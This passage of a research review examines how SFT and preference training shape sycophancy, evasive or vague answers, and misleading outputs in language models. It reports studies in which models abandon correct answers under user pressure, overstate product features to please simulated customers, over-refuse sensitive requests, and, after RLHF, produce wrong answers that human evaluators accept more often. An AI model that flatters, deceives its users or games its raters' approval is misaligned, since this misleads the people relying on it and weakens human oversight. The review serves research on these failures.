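| Push | 1.50 | 3.00 |
| Gap after | −0.40 | 1.57 |
| Answer after | Sydney | Canberra |

The suggestion shifts the trained model twice as far as the base model, reducing Canberra from 97 times as likely as Sydney to about five times. But the trained model keeps its answer while the base model switches, so counting changed answers would rate the trained model as less sycophantic. The same resistance to changing its answer would also make the trained model keep a wrong answer when the user was right.

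Yao and colleagues applied this to 13 checkpoints from five model lines, Olmo 2, Llama 3.1, Tülu 3 (which also starts from the Llama 3.1 base model), Qwen2.5 and Mistral. Post-training increased the typical lead of a model's answer over the next-ranked one by a factor of about two to twenty. Accuracy changed much less, by a few points on three of the four datasets.

Yao and colleagues varied who made the suggestion. Base models already responded more to a professor than to a stranger who "gets these things wrong almost every time". The researchers made ten such comparisons on four datasets and five model lineages. In 196 of the 200 cases, the same source had more influence on both the base model and the finished model. They conclude that deference to a claim in the prompt comes from pretraining.

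That is true of the ranking, but less clearly of the strength. Much of the effect did not depend on anyone endorsing the answer. The sentence "One of the listed options is B" moved models at least half as far towards B as a professor's statement did. In base models, the user's opinion added only about one unit of log-odds to this effect, multiplying the odds by 2.7. In the finished Olmo 2, Qwen2.5 and Mistral models, a professor's or user's opinion added two to four units. The Llama models changed little. Later training therefore often made models give more weight to the user's opinion, even where this was hidden because they also held more firmly to their own answers.

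The result was different when users objected after the model had answered. When a user wrote "Are you sure? I don't think that's right", the three base models that could be tested mostly kept their correct answers. Grouped by how firmly the model held them, at most 20% of these answers were given up in each group, except for Qwen2.5's least firm. Every trained checkpoint gave up correct answers more often than its base model did at the same firmness. The finished models gave up more than half of their least firm answers and between 6% and 52% of their firmest.

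The models were already sycophantic after SFT. In Tülu 3, sycophancy was highest at the SFT checkpoint and DPO reduced it, while in Olmo 2 it rose at every stage. A reply that named a wrong answer had a much stronger effect. Trained models adopted the wrong answer on 61–100% of questions they had answered correctly, compared with 12–52% when the same sentence came before the question. Olmo 2 gave up all of its firmest answers. The finished Qwen2.5 model was an exception and gave up about a quarter of its firmest answers, fewer than its base model did. Post-training can therefore reduce sycophancy as well as increase it.

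### A rise taught by unremarkable comparisons

The strongest evidence that preference training can create sycophancy comes from Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*. They asked Olmo 3 7B multiple-choice questions it could answer, then objected in eleven ways, from "Are you sure?" to "That's wrong! Acknowledge the mistake", without naming another answer. The model gave up a correct answer 12% of the time after SFT and 32% after DPO. The last stage of training hardly changed the rate.

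No human raters chose between the answers in the DPO data. For 125,000 pairs, a fixed rule favored the answer from Qwen3-32B over the one from the much smaller Qwen3-0.6B, because a student model can learn from the difference in quality. For another 125,000, GPT-4.1 judged answers from a pool of 23 models. The remaining 10,000 pairs were longer conversations.

The researchers searched this data for examples of the behaviour that training on it had produced. Only 4% of the examples had more than one turn, and 11 involved a user correcting a fact. In those 11, both answers complied with the user and differed only in quality. The researchers then used an AI judge to score every pair for agreement with the user, which appeared in 5.9% of chosen answers and 6.4% of rejected ones. When exactly one answer endorsed a user's false premise, that answer was chosen only 10.6% of the time.

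The data thus penalised open agreement with falsehoods, yet the model became much more likely to abandon a correct answer when a user objected. A person reading the pairs one at a time would have found the choices sensible and seen no sign of this effect.

Blank and colleagues traced the effect to the two models that wrote the answers. Qwen3-32B gave way to objections 13.6% of the time and Qwen3-0.6B only 0.6%. Training Olmo 3 on just the pairs of their answers, with the large model's answer preferred, raised its rate to 38% (35% in the paper's main text). Swapping the labels, so that the small model's answers were always preferred, cut the rate to 0.6%. Both runs used the same prompts and answers, so the direction of the preference must account for the difference.

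The swap is not a practical remedy. The resulting model answered only 39% of a broad set of test questions correctly, compared with 56% for the SFT checkpoint, partly because it often failed to give a readable answer. It still gave way 82% of the time when an objection named a wrong answer. The small Qwen model likewise resisted bare objections but gave way to 59% of those that named an answer, so it may resist bare objections more because it repeats itself than because it has good judgement.

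Across 15 pairs of writer models, the ratio between the two models' sycophancy rates explained 76% of the variation in the student's rate, but some pairs fit this poorly. Qwen3-14B gave way slightly less often than Qwen3-4B (5.3% against 6.7%), yet favouring its answers doubled the student's rate to 24.5%, while favouring the 4B model's answers cut it to 6.6%. This suggests that the larger model's ability, or something that accompanies ability, mattered more than its sycophancy. A pair of Olmo 2 models suggests the opposite, because the smaller model was more sycophantic and favouring it raised the student's rate to 17.9%, while favouring the larger one left the rate at about 12%. Writer models can pass on sycophancy through answers that don't show it, but their own sycophancy rates probably explain only part of the effect on the student.

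Removing the harmful examples did not work either, because the sycophancy did not come from a small group of them. A method that had eliminated 63% of another unwanted behaviour by removing 30,000 examples had little effect on sycophancy, even when it removed up to 60,000. A different method picked out the 25,000 pairs that should have been the most sycophantic, but training on them raised the rate of sycophancy by less than 3 points more than training on 25,000 random pairs.

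The amount of data mattered more than how it was selected. The student gave way 14% of the time with 10,000 random pairs and 27% with 50,000. With 75,000, it nearly matched the official DPO checkpoint. Each pair seems to carry a tiny part of the signal.

Six other methods that contrast a preferred answer with a rejected one raised the sycophancy rate at least as much as DPO did. Supervised fine-tuning on the chosen answers alone produced less than half of DPO's increase, so most of the effect came from the contrast. This also limits what Yang and colleagues' measure of exposure can show, because a dataset may contain very little sycophancy and still teach it if the preferred answers differ from the rejected ones in some way linked to sycophancy.

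The covariance formula allows a trait to spread by association in this way, but here the association extends from one situation to another. Choosing a stronger model's answers to ordinary requests changes how the student responds when challenged. Because a rule and an AI judge made the choices, the experiment cannot show that human raters overlooked anything. But human raters would probably have preferred most of the stronger model's answers too, and reading them more carefully would not have exposed the problem.

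### Why studies of the same models disagree

Yang et al. and Blank et al. both tested Olmo 3 and Tülu 3, so readers can compare their results for the same stage. The table shows the percentage-point change in each score from the SFT checkpoint to the DPO checkpoint.

| Test | Olmo 3 | Tülu 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Objection naming no answer (Blank and colleagues) | +19.1 | −4.4 |
| Objection naming a wrong answer (Blank and colleagues) | −0.8 | −10.2 |
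| Rebuttals (Yang and colleagues) | +3.3 | −5.8 |
| Stated opinions (Yang and colleagues) | +2.2 | +7.2 |
| Social sycophancy (Yang and colleagues) | +4.0 | −0.8 |

The large rise in Olmo 3 appeared only when the objection named no answer. When it named one, the SFT checkpoint already gave in 97.5% of the time, so the rate had almost no room to rise. Yang and colleagues' rebuttals contained arguments as well as doubt, and the SFT checkpoint already scored about 60%. Strong objections therefore make SFT look responsible and hide the effect of DPO, which weak objections reveal.

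Tülu 3's results are more consistent. In all three tests where a user disputes an answer, DPO made the model less likely to abandon it, and Yao and colleagues found the same. The training data is a likely reason for the difference from Olmo 3, since an AI judge picked the winners in Tülu 3's pairs from a varied pool of models. When Blank and colleagues kept Tülu 3's prompts but used the Qwen rule to produce the pairs, the rate of abandoned answers rose from 11% to 27%. The two sets of pairs moved the same SFT checkpoint in opposite directions, so "preference training" is too broad a label for the cause.

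Blank and colleagues used only questions that all 49 of their models answered correctly, which were about 7% of the original set and leaned towards simple facts. This keeps the questions the same at every stage, but may leave out the hard ones on which a user's objection deserves some weight. In the rebuttal test, each checkpoint instead faces objections to whatever it answered correctly, so the questions differ between checkpoints.

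Base models are the hardest to compare because they have not been trained to hold a conversation. Yao and colleagues gave them the chat format used by the models later trained from them, but had to leave out the Olmo 2 base model because it stopped answering with a letter in its second reply. Yang and colleagues removed rebuttal-test answers in which base models began making up their own questions.

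In *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models*, Huang and Cai (2026) followed 741 checkpoints from 30 lines of development. Each trial included a short first-person story and a request for a moral verdict. In one story, the narrator puts peanuts in cookies for a friend with a deadly nut allergy. Huang and Cai wrote the assistant's first verdict, "wrong" in some trials and "acceptable" in others, and recorded whether the model kept it after the user's next message. They used plain "User" and "Assistant" labels and flagged checkpoints that failed a test of basic comprehension.

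Some of those messages applied no pressure ("I have been looking at this particular question again this evening"). At the end of its first stage of pretraining, Olmo 3 abandoned the verdict 46% of the time after this neutral message. Without such a control, a base model that cannot keep to any answer looks sycophantic. Yang and colleagues' high rebuttal scores for base models, from 59% to 78%, may partly reflect this inability to keep to an answer.

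With the neutral message as a baseline, Huang and Cai still found that most models gave way to pressure before any post-training. This seems to contradict Yao and colleagues, but a model may keep its own answer and readily drop one that somebody else wrote for it, especially on a moral question. The base models also differ. In Olmo 3, the effect of a user's contrary opinion rose from 24 to 59 percentage points within 2,000 steps, just as developers began to mix instruction-style examples into the later part of pretraining. Modern base models have often been trained on such examples, so a behaviour found in a base model was not necessarily learned from ordinary text.

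Between the base model and the finished model, the effect of pressure typically changed by 11 percentage points, rising in some models and falling in others. There was a larger change, hidden by the average, in which verdicts a model would give up. On the peanut story, a contrary opinion raised the chance of abandoning the verdict from 12% to 94% in one model built on Llama 3.1 8B, and from 49% to 60% in another built on the same base.

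In general, base models predicted little of this pattern. In the lines of development that used both SFT and DPO, SFT set part of it and DPO set most of the rest. For Tülu 3 70B, Huang and Cai listed the 20% of stories on which the finished model was most sensitive to pressure. The equivalent list from its DPO checkpoint matched 90% of those stories, and the best list from a different model with the same base matched 50%, compared with 20% expected by chance. A developer who sees an unchanged sycophancy score after preference training could therefore miss that the model now gives way on different questions.

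### Validation, indirectness and the human baseline

Most of these tests have a right answer, or at least a verdict that the model visibly abandons, but much advice has neither. Cheng and colleagues built the ELEPHANT benchmark (2025) to measure social sycophancy, in which a model protects a user's self-image without necessarily saying anything false. Yang and colleagues used ELEPHANT as their social test.

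The benchmark includes 3,027 open-ended requests for advice, 3,777 statements that rest on assumptions, and 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. In each of those posts, the community decided that the person had. GPT-4o judges whether each model reply validates the user's feelings, avoids direct guidance or accepts the user's framing. It scores human replies the same way, as a baseline.

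In Yao and colleagues' summary of the main results, 11 models protected the user's self-image an average of 45 percentage points more than people did. In a separate set of moral conflicts told from both sides, the models sided with whichever party was asking in 48% of cases.

In Yang and colleagues' comparison, SFT accounted for most of the rise in social sycophancy. Validation and indirectness jumped at that stage in all three model families. Acceptance of the user's framing was already common in the base models and changed less.

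A high score is not always a fault, because the human baseline records how people answered rather than how they should have, and someone in distress may need validation. *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy* (Li, Barry and colleagues, 2026) proposes a stricter test with three conditions: the user gives a cue, such as a belief or a self-description; the answer shifts towards it; and the shift damages the answer, for example by leaving out a needed correction or a relevant alternative. By this standard, a sympathetic reply that still tells the user they were wrong is not sycophantic. Part of the jump at SFT may be models learning to be polite. Validation of people whom the forum judged to be in the wrong also rose at SFT, and this is more suspect.

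If the claim about visible and hidden traits is right, preference training should reduce open flattery but not social sycophancy. None of these studies shows this, because none measured open flattery separately at each stage. The closest evidence is that DPO lowered Tülu 3's rebuttal score by 5.8 points and its social score by only 0.8. In SmolLM3, preference training lowered the two scores by 5.4 and 2.4 points. These results tentatively support the claim, because abandoning a correct answer is easier to recognise as a fault than excessive validation. In Olmo 3, however, both scores rose by similar amounts.

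The contrast is much sharper between the base and finished models. The rebuttal score fell in all three families, while the social score rose by 26 to 34 points. But most of that rise happened during SFT, and the base models' rebuttal scores are the least reliable figures in the comparison.

Flattery and quieter forms of deference seem distinct enough for training to affect them differently. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (2025) found that agreement and praise follow separate directions inside a model. In *Gotta Catch them all*, Jain, Yost and Abdullah (2026) instructed a Gemma 2 model to agree with users out of warmth, to win approval or to avoid conflict. An AI judge choosing from five labels correctly identified the approval-seeking answers, which contained the most flattery, 72% of the time. It identified the conflict-avoiding answers 19% of the time, which is about the rate expected from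 guessing. This suggests that flattery is easier to recognise than quieter deference, but it doesn't measure what a rater would miss, because naming the motive behind an answer is harder than noticing that the answer is too agreeable.

There is little evidence on whether people notice sycophancy. *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models* (Batzner, Stocker and colleagues, 2025) identified five main ways of measuring sycophancy and found that current research did not evaluate how people perceive it. According to Yao and colleagues, Cheng and colleagues found that preference datasets reward social sycophancy. That finding does not establish whether raters missed the deference or noticed it and liked the answer anyway, so social sycophancy may not be a hidden trait.

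## Evasive answers, from refusal to vagueness

An evasive answer fails to give the information or judgement the user asked for. One kind is the indirect advice that ELEPHANT counts as social sycophancy. Any rater can spot a flat refusal, but a vague reply is harder to catch, and so is a partial answer that doesn't mention what it leaves out. If preference training removes only what raters see, penalising refusals should leave vague and partial answers as common as before or make them more common.

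### When raters rewarded refusals

Anthropic's early assistants refused too much. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) collected two sets of comparisons from crowd workers. For one set, workers asked for help and chose the more helpful and honest answer. For the other, they tried to provoke harmful answers and chose the more harmful one, which the models were then trained to avoid. Early in the project, many of the resulting models gave the same exaggerated replies to anything remotely sensitive, such as recommending therapy to users who expressed any displeasure.

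The researchers blamed the evasive answers on an imbalance between helpfulness and harmlessness. "I can't answer that" is probably enough for a very good harmlessness score, and a model only has to recognise harmful requests to learn it. Being helpful takes more skill, so it improved more slowly. The workers' task also contributed, because they always picked the worse answer. Models could learn from this data what not to do, but little about how to reply well to a harmful request. The researchers wanted a "hostage negotiator" that would explain the harm and perhaps talk the person out of it. Training on a larger share of ordinary requests for help partly solved the problem.

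Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) say in *Constitutional AI* that crowd workers had rewarded evasiveness. The researchers replaced human judgements of harmlessness with those of an AI model that applied 16 written principles, but kept human judgements of helpfulness. They describe the new assistant as "virtually never evasive", but support this with sample answers rather than a measured rate.

The researchers also changed the instructions for the crowd workers who evaluated the models. When two answers were equally harmless, workers now had to prefer the one that explained its objection. Under this rule, the older kind of model's harmlessness score fell late in training, and the researchers suspect this was because the model was becoming more evasive. So workers had been able to see refusals all along, but they were originally asked to judge only harm, and refusals score well on that.

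When Bai and colleagues trained the model for too long with the new method, it also picked up a stock phrase, telling people "you are valid, valued, and cared for" in reply to most hostile prompts. Its reply to a question about whether white people are superior did begin with a clear "No", so the phrase was padding rather than evasion.

### Honest uncertainty, justified caution and evasion

Refusing or hedging can be the right thing to do. Suppose a neighbour's burglar alarm has been ringing for two days while he is abroad, and someone asks a chatbot how to switch it off. Here are three invented replies:

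- "I don't know, because it depends on the make. The box on the wall usually shows the maker's name and phone number."
- "I won't explain how to disable an alarm on someone else's house, but the council may be able to have it silenced."
- "Alarm systems vary, and many factors affect the best approach. You may wish to explore the available options."

Three questions separate these kinds of answers. Could the model have given more of what the user asked for? If so, is there a reason for holding back that would still seem good if stated openly? Can the user tell what is missing?

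| Reply | Could the model have given more? | Good reason to hold back? | Can the user see the gap? | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "It depends on the make" | No | Not needed | Yes | Honest uncertainty |
| "I won't explain" | Yes | Yes, a burglar could ask the same thing | Yes | Justified caution |
| "Alarm systems vary" | Yes | No | No | Evasion |

A reply's wording does not always show whether it is evasive. "It depends on the make" would also be evasive if the user had named the make and the model could describe that alarm when asked in another way. A rater who sees only one exchange usually cannot check whether the model could do so. The question about the gap also identifies a fourth kind of reply, which gives general tips about alarms but leaves out how to switch one off, with no mention of the omission. There may be a good reason for the omission, but the user could mistake the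 tips for a complete answer.

Even the same rater can judge a non-committal reply in two ways. Ghafouri and colleagues found scores of 87 and 54 for a chatbot's reply that it had no strong opinion on whether Kanye West is a good role model. They point out that a reader could fairly call the reply balanced or evasive.

This is also difficult for AI judges. *CLaC at SemEval-2026 Task 6* (2026) sorts politicians' interview answers into nine types, including dodging, deflection, half-answers and claims of ignorance. *Prompt-Based Clarity Evaluation and Topic Detection in Political Question Answering* (2026) found that labelling the type of evasion was a more fragile task for models than judging an answer's clarity. Giving the models more examples did not reliably help.

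### From no answer to a wrong answer

A model that stops avoiding questions may answer them badly. *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable* (Zhou, Schellaert et al., 2024) tested 32 models from the GPT, LLaMA and BLOOM families, released between 2020 and 2023. The tasks were adding numbers of up to 100 digits, solving anagrams, naming the largest city within a given distance of another city, answering science questions and reorganising information such as schedules. The researchers worded each question 15 ways and used simple rules to sort about 4.2 million answers into correct, incorrect and avoidant.

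Models with more training of all kinds gave more correct answers, but they also gave more wrong ones, because they avoided fewer questions. Avoidance fell sharply between the smallest GPT-3 model and text-davinci-003, rose slightly in GPT-3.5-turbo and almost disappeared in GPT-4. The change was milder in the LLaMA family. To track it, the researchers calculated the share of failures that were wrong answers:

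incorrect / (incorrect + avoidant)

In an invented example, a model's answers go from 20% correct, 60% avoidant and 20% incorrect to 50% correct, 10% avoidant and 40% incorrect. The model now gives 2.5 times as many correct answers but also twice as many incorrect ones, and incorrect answers rise from 25% to 80% of its failures (avoidant and incorrect answers combined).

Avoidance would be most useful on hard questions, but it rarely rose faster than errors as questions became harder. Models were also unreliable on easy questions, and no LLaMA model got even 60% of the easiest ones right.

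The researchers then asked people, mostly non-experts, to label models' answers as correct, incorrect or avoidant, or to say they were unsure. People often accepted wrong answers, except on easy additions and a wider range of anagrams, where an answer is quick to check. They could tell which questions were hard but did not reject more of the answers to them. In this sense a visible failure had given way to one that people often missed. Bai and colleagues had warned of this in the earlier of their two papers, after their model gave a history of the word "gaol" with mistakes that most readers could find only by looking them up. They wrote that once errors are subtle enough, human feedback no longer penalises them properly.

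However, much of the avoidance that disappeared had little to do with restraint, because the category included any output that was not an answer and the older models often produced gibberish. Trained models were more likely to avoid a question by admitting that they did not know, but this improvement was inconsistent and too small to offset the overall fall in avoidance. The clearest increase was in the risk to users, since people act on a plausible wrong answer but not on gibberish.

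The study also does not isolate the effect of preference training. It includes three Llama 2 models and six BLOOM models in matched versions, with and without later training. The BLOOM models' later training was only supervised fine-tuning on many tasks, yet they showed the same pattern. Learning to follow instructions may therefore be enough to turn non-answers into wrong answers.

Zhou and colleagues partly blame developers who wanted models that are "never evasive", and cite *Constitutional AI*. But that paper dealt with harmful requests, and nothing in the study connects these to sums and anagrams. Zhou and colleagues later collected anecdotes of o1-preview, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and two other models from 2024 still trying to answer questions beyond their ability.

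### Sales talk in a simulated shop

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Bullshit*, come closer to isolating preference training. They take the term "bullshit" from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, who used it for speech that is indifferent to the truth. They look for four forms of it:

- Empty rhetoric is fluent text without substance.
- Paltering is the use of selected true statements to mislead.
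- Weasel words are vague qualifiers that avoid a firm statement.
- Unverified claims are confident assertions without evidence.

Weasel words fit the definition of evasiveness directly. Paltering can be evasive too, because it leaves out what the user most needs to know.

The researchers compared Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B, each before and after preference training. They took the trained models from their earlier paper, *RLHS* (2025), which compares ratings given immediately with ratings given after the evaluator has seen a simulated outcome, and used the ones trained on immediate satisfaction. In the printed examples, the models already wrote like polite shop assistants before this training, so the comparison probably measures the effect of an extra round of preference training, not of all the training after the base model.

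In the main test, a customer wants a product with a certain feature, such as a television with an OLED screen. The customer sees only prices, while the model also sees specifications. The table shows how much more often each form appeared after training, apparently in percentage points. The second test covers 100 assistant roles, many in sales or advice, and the third covers political questions.

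| Form | Simulated shop | Assistant roles | Political questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty rhetoric | +39.8 | +9.4 | +6.1 |
| Paltering | +57.8 | +7.9 | +4.1 |
| Weasel words | +26.8 | +9.9 | +9.8 |
| Unverified claims | +55.6 | +9.4 | +4.2 |

More than 80% of the trained model's answers in the shop earned the top satisfaction rating, a rise of 48%.

The clearest result comes from products whose specifications did not mention the feature. After training, the share of Llama 3's answers conveying that the feature was unknown fell from 62.3% to 9.7%, while the share wrongly telling customers that the product had it rose from 20.9% to 84.5%. The shares of all answer types add up to 100%, so the lost admissions must have become definite claims, nearly all of them favourable. Llama 2 changed in much the same way. This is good evidence that honest uncertainty was replaced mainly by false assertions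 rather than by vagueness.

The models could apparently still identify the specifications. Liang and colleagues asked them multiple-choice questions about each feature and used the probability of a "yes" as a measure of belief. Their "Bullshit Index" is 1 minus the absolute value of the correlation between these beliefs and the model's claims to the customer. It rose by 0.285 with training, because the claims became less correlated with the beliefs. A model that claims nearly every product has the feature will score high almost automatically, since its claims barely vary. This pattern is consistent with indifference to the truth, but it could also be a simple tendency to say yes.

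Weasel words became more common after training, but they did less harm. The researchers estimated how much each of the four forms reduced the value of customers' purchases when the other three stayed the same. The loss linked to weasel words fell from 0.15 before training to nothing measurable afterward, while the loss linked to paltering rose from 0.49 to 0.89.

The labels are a weak point. An AI judge, o3-mini, marked the answers, and its instructions list "might" and "could" among the signs of weasel words, so an honest hedge can count as one. When a customer asked which televisions had HDR, a feature the specifications did not mention, Llama 3 originally recommended one but added that it was not certain and that the customer should check the product page. After training, it called two of the televisions "likely to have HDR capability". Both replies contain vague qualifiers, but only the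 first makes it clear that the information is missing.

To check the AI judge, the researchers had 1,200 people label replies from 30 of the assistant-role scenarios, with ten people for each combination of scenario and form. People barely agreed with one another, scoring 0.03 for weasel words, 0.11 for paltering, and 0.18 for both empty rhetoric and unverified claims, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The AI judge matched the majority on 70% of scenarios for empty rhetoric and paltering, 83% for weasel words and 90% for unverified claims. It matched the majority in every case where at least 80% of the people agreed.

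Low agreement on weasel words does not prove that people overlook them, because most replies seem to have contained some, and agreement scores tend to be low when nearly every item belongs in the same category. The paltering labels have a more serious problem, which is that participants saw only the user's question and the reply. Without the facts the assistant had, they often had to guess whether it had left something out.

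In a second study, 300 people read the judge's reasoning and agreed with it 89–96% of the time, but the researchers acknowledge that reading it probably influenced the participants. Neither study checked labels from the simulated shop, where the increases were largest. The result for unmentioned features is more reliable because it depends on what the model claimed about a listed feature rather than on a judgment of what counts as vague.

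### Refusals that became partial answers

OpenAI deliberately replaced many refusals with partial answers in its GPT-5 models. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) explains why, using two requests for the same technical details about igniting fireworks material. An older model, o3, answered one in full and flatly refused the other, which was worded slightly more suspiciously. It had learned to judge the user's apparent intent, which is easy to disguise.

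The new method judges the answer instead. During supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to choose between a full answer, a partial answer without operational detail, and a refusal that gives a reason and suggests alternatives. Reinforcement learning then uses two AI-generated scores between 0 and 1:

reward = helpfulness × safety

Suppose the reward is the helpfulness score multiplied by the safety score. A full but dangerous answer that scores 0.9 for helpfulness and 0.2 for safety gets a reward of 0.18. A bare refusal that scores 0.1 for helpfulness and 1 for safety gets 0.10, and a safe partial answer that scores 0.6 and 1 gets 0.60, so training favours the partial answer.

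OpenAI used about 9,000 prompts from ChatGPT users to test two models that differed only in their safety training. An AI grader rated the helpfulness of safe answers from 1 to 4. On malicious prompts, the new method raised the average rating by more than a point. Part of that gain comes from the scale, on which a bare refusal gets 1 and a reply with safety education gets 2, even if that reply does nothing for the user's task.

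Human reviewers also preferred the new method. They compared the new and old models' answers to 2,000 prompts, with three to five people judging each pair without seeing OpenAI's safety policy. They found the new model more helpful in 53% of comparisons and the old one in 30%. They rated 90% of the new model's answers safe, compared with 87% of the old model's.

These partial answers are evasive if they do not state what they leave out. GPT-5's reply to the fireworks request is justified caution, because it lists the details it will not give and suggests where a professional could find them. The helpfulness score is also meant to reward transparent refusals, but reviewers judged only safety, helpfulness and the balance between the two. They did not report whether they could tell what an answer had left out. A partial answer that does not state its omissions may look more helpful than one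 that does, just as raters often prefer answers without hedges. The controlled test therefore shows that partial answers can replace refusals without a loss of safety, but not whether unstated omissions became more common.

*ALTSTEER* (2026) describes a growing body of work that trains models to add explanations and safer alternatives to their refusals. This training makes evasion harder to count. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026) distinguishes explicit refusals from partial compliance and from replies where the reader has to infer that the model is not complying. A search for phrases like "I can't help" would miss many of the last two.

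### Hedging and non-answers in 2026

Recent measurements suggest that missing hedges are now a bigger problem than excessive ones, at least on factual questions. In *Wrong with Confidence* (2026), models hedged 24.7% of their wrong answers and 11.1% of their correct ones. Hedging was only slightly better than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones, and 40.2% of unhedged answers were wrong.

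Some of the questions left out necessary context, such as who or what they were about. Models either asked for clarification or attempted an answer, and only 27 of the 471 attempted answers stated an assumption or mentioned the missing context. By the test above, the models could not properly have given what the user asked for, but in the rest of these answers they guessed without saying so. The study does not compare stages of training, so we cannot tell from it where the habit came from.

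Training can also teach models to admit when they cannot answer. *Abstain-R1* (2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter model using reinforcement learning with automatically checkable rewards. The model became better at declining unanswerable questions and explaining what was missing, but needless refusals also rose modestly.

A model that learns to say "I don't know" in training may not do so in new situations. In *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning* (2025), half of the training prompts told the model to reply "I don't know" to unanswerable questions. When the researchers left this instruction out of the test prompts, the model's accuracy on such questions fell to zero.

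### The missing link between refusals and vagueness

None of these studies counts both refusals and vague answers on the same prompts before and after training, so they can't show that vagueness replaced refusals. They report two separate trends. In 2022, Anthropic reported that its own models refused fewer sensitive requests. In 2025, Liang and colleagues found more weasel words in Llama models, most clearly in answers to customers' questions about ordinary products, which a model has no reason to refuse.

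Some of the vagueness may also come from supervised fine-tuning, the stage at which indirect advice jumped in the sycophancy tests.

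## Experiments on whether training makes wrong answers more convincing

People disagree about which answers are vague, so evasiveness is hard to count. Questions with a known right answer avoid this problem. Researchers can ask people to judge a model's answers from before and after preference training, then compare the share of wrong answers that people accept as correct, called the false positive rate. If the rate rises, the errors that remain after training have become harder to catch, even if there are fewer of them.

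In 2024, Wen and colleagues ran the best-known experiment on whether training makes wrong answers more convincing to human evaluators. A later check of its code has changed which conclusions the experiment supports.

### Two tasks and three rewards

The first task used questions about passages of around 5,000 tokens. The researchers kept two of each question's four answer options, the correct one and the wrong one that had fooled the most people. The model had to pick one and argue for it. In the second task, the model wrote a Python program to solve a problem. The program was correct if it passed all of the problem's tests, an average of 34 per problem.

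Both starting models had about 7 billion parameters. The researchers fine-tuned Llama 2 on 531 example answers with arguments, and DeepSeek-Coder on 2,148 sample programs. They then applied reinforcement learning with three different rewards:

- The general reward model for the reading task learned from 38,716 votes on Chatbot Arena.
- The task-specific reward model learned from people's verdicts on answers and arguments of the same kind, which Khan and colleagues had collected for an earlier study.
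- For programming, there were too few human verdicts to train a reward model. In a pilot study, people had checked each program with an average of 2.4 simple tests, so the researchers rewarded any program that passed the problem's two easiest tests.

The programming rule imitated human judgement well. Its verdicts correlated with people's verdicts at 0.59, almost as high as the correlation between two people (0.63). True correctness correlated with people's verdicts at only 0.49.

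The evaluators were more careful than typical raters. For the reading task, the researchers hired 45 native English speakers, many of them teachers, writers or editors, and kept 35 after a trial that removed those who blindly agreed with the model. For programming, they kept 10 of 20 students with Python experience. Evaluators had three minutes per reading question, with the passage on the screen, and ten minutes per program, which they could run on their own tests. They earned more for correct verdicts, did not know which version of the model had produced an answer, and never saw the same question twice.

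### What the evaluators accepted

Each comparison covered 250 questions. Correctness barely changed in any of the three, but approval rose in all of them.

| Measure | Reading, general reward | Reading, task-specific reward | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in approval | +9.4 points | +6.0 points | +14.3 points |
| Mistaken verdicts | 40.8% → 48.2% | 42.9% → 58.5% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| False positive rate | 46.7% → 70.2% | 41.0% → 65.1% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

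After training with the task-specific reward, the evaluators did worse than they would have by tossing a coin.

The first two rows also reveal where the extra approval went. Approved answers are either right or wrong, and mistaken verdicts are either wrong answers approved or right answers turned down. As shares of all answers, therefore,

wrong answers approved = (approval + mistaken verdicts − correctness) / 2

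Assuming correctness stayed the same, the share of answers that were both wrong and approved rose by 8.4 points with the general reward, 10.8 points with the task-specific reward and about 14 points in programming. Nearly all of the added approval therefore went to wrong answers. With the task-specific reward, evaluators also approved fewer right answers than before.

Individual error rates rose for 71% of evaluators with the task-specific reward, 76% with the general reward and 90% in programming, so a few gullible evaluators could not have produced this result. The programming figure comes from only ten people and was barely significant. The evaluators did not try less hard, since they used the full three minutes on both versions of the reading model and spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds against 540). The false positive rates come from questions that both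 versions of the model got wrong, so harder questions can't explain the change.

In a control experiment on 160 of the questions, Wen and colleagues rewarded the models for true correctness instead. The models became more accurate, and the false positive rate rose much less. The effect therefore depends on the reward used in reinforcement learning.

### How the errors changed

The evaluators also explained their verdicts. In the reading task, the model invented evidence both before and after training, but before training the evidence was often irrelevant or nonsensical. In one argument, the starting model defended option A and then switched to defending B, which an evaluator noticed. After training, the model argued consistently for one answer. In a question about open-access journals, the trained model supported the wrong option with invented statistics, and an evaluator cited them as a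 reason to agree. The trained model also quoted real fragments of a passage that seemed to support a wrong answer, which could mislead even evaluators who looked up the quotation.

In programming, the starting model's faulty programs typically failed the first test an evaluator wrote, while the trained model's could pass all three to five of the evaluator's tests. In one example, the trained model's program passed 26.8% of the full set of tests and the starting model's passed 58.3%, but only the trained model's fooled the evaluator. The trained model also made fewer of the mistakes that evaluators looked for first, such as reading past the end of a list. Its faulty programs had more tangled logic and fewer helper functions, so evaluators struggled to follow them and relied on their tests instead.

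As the claim about hidden traits predicts, the number of wrong answers hardly changed, but more of them were of a kind that evaluators missed. Wen and colleagues also tried a detector that reads a model's activations. It had been almost perfect at spotting flawed programs from a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to sabotage code, but it did little better than guessing on the programs in this experiment.

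### A reward model without the story

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2025), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, traced much of the reading result to the experiment's setup. They had meant to build on the study, and their first runs with its code reproduced the rise in reward without a rise in accuracy. But the trained models each gave one letter, either A or B, about 98% of the time. Even the published SFT checkpoint answered B in 88.5% of cases.

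The code suggested why. During training, the model saw only the first 482 tokens of each story. When Chandna and colleagues asked GPT-4o to compare the full and shortened stories, it judged that in about 86–88% of cases the shortened one lacked the information needed to answer the question. The reward model saw the question, the two options and the argument, but none of the story, so it could favour arguments that sounded plausible but could not check them.

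Under these conditions, the model could seldom work out the right answer, and the reward model could not distinguish right answers from wrong ones. The experiment's design therefore largely explains why correctness did not improve. Readers would have had trouble discovering this from the paper, because a table in its appendix lists the story as an input to neither model, although the trained model received part of it.

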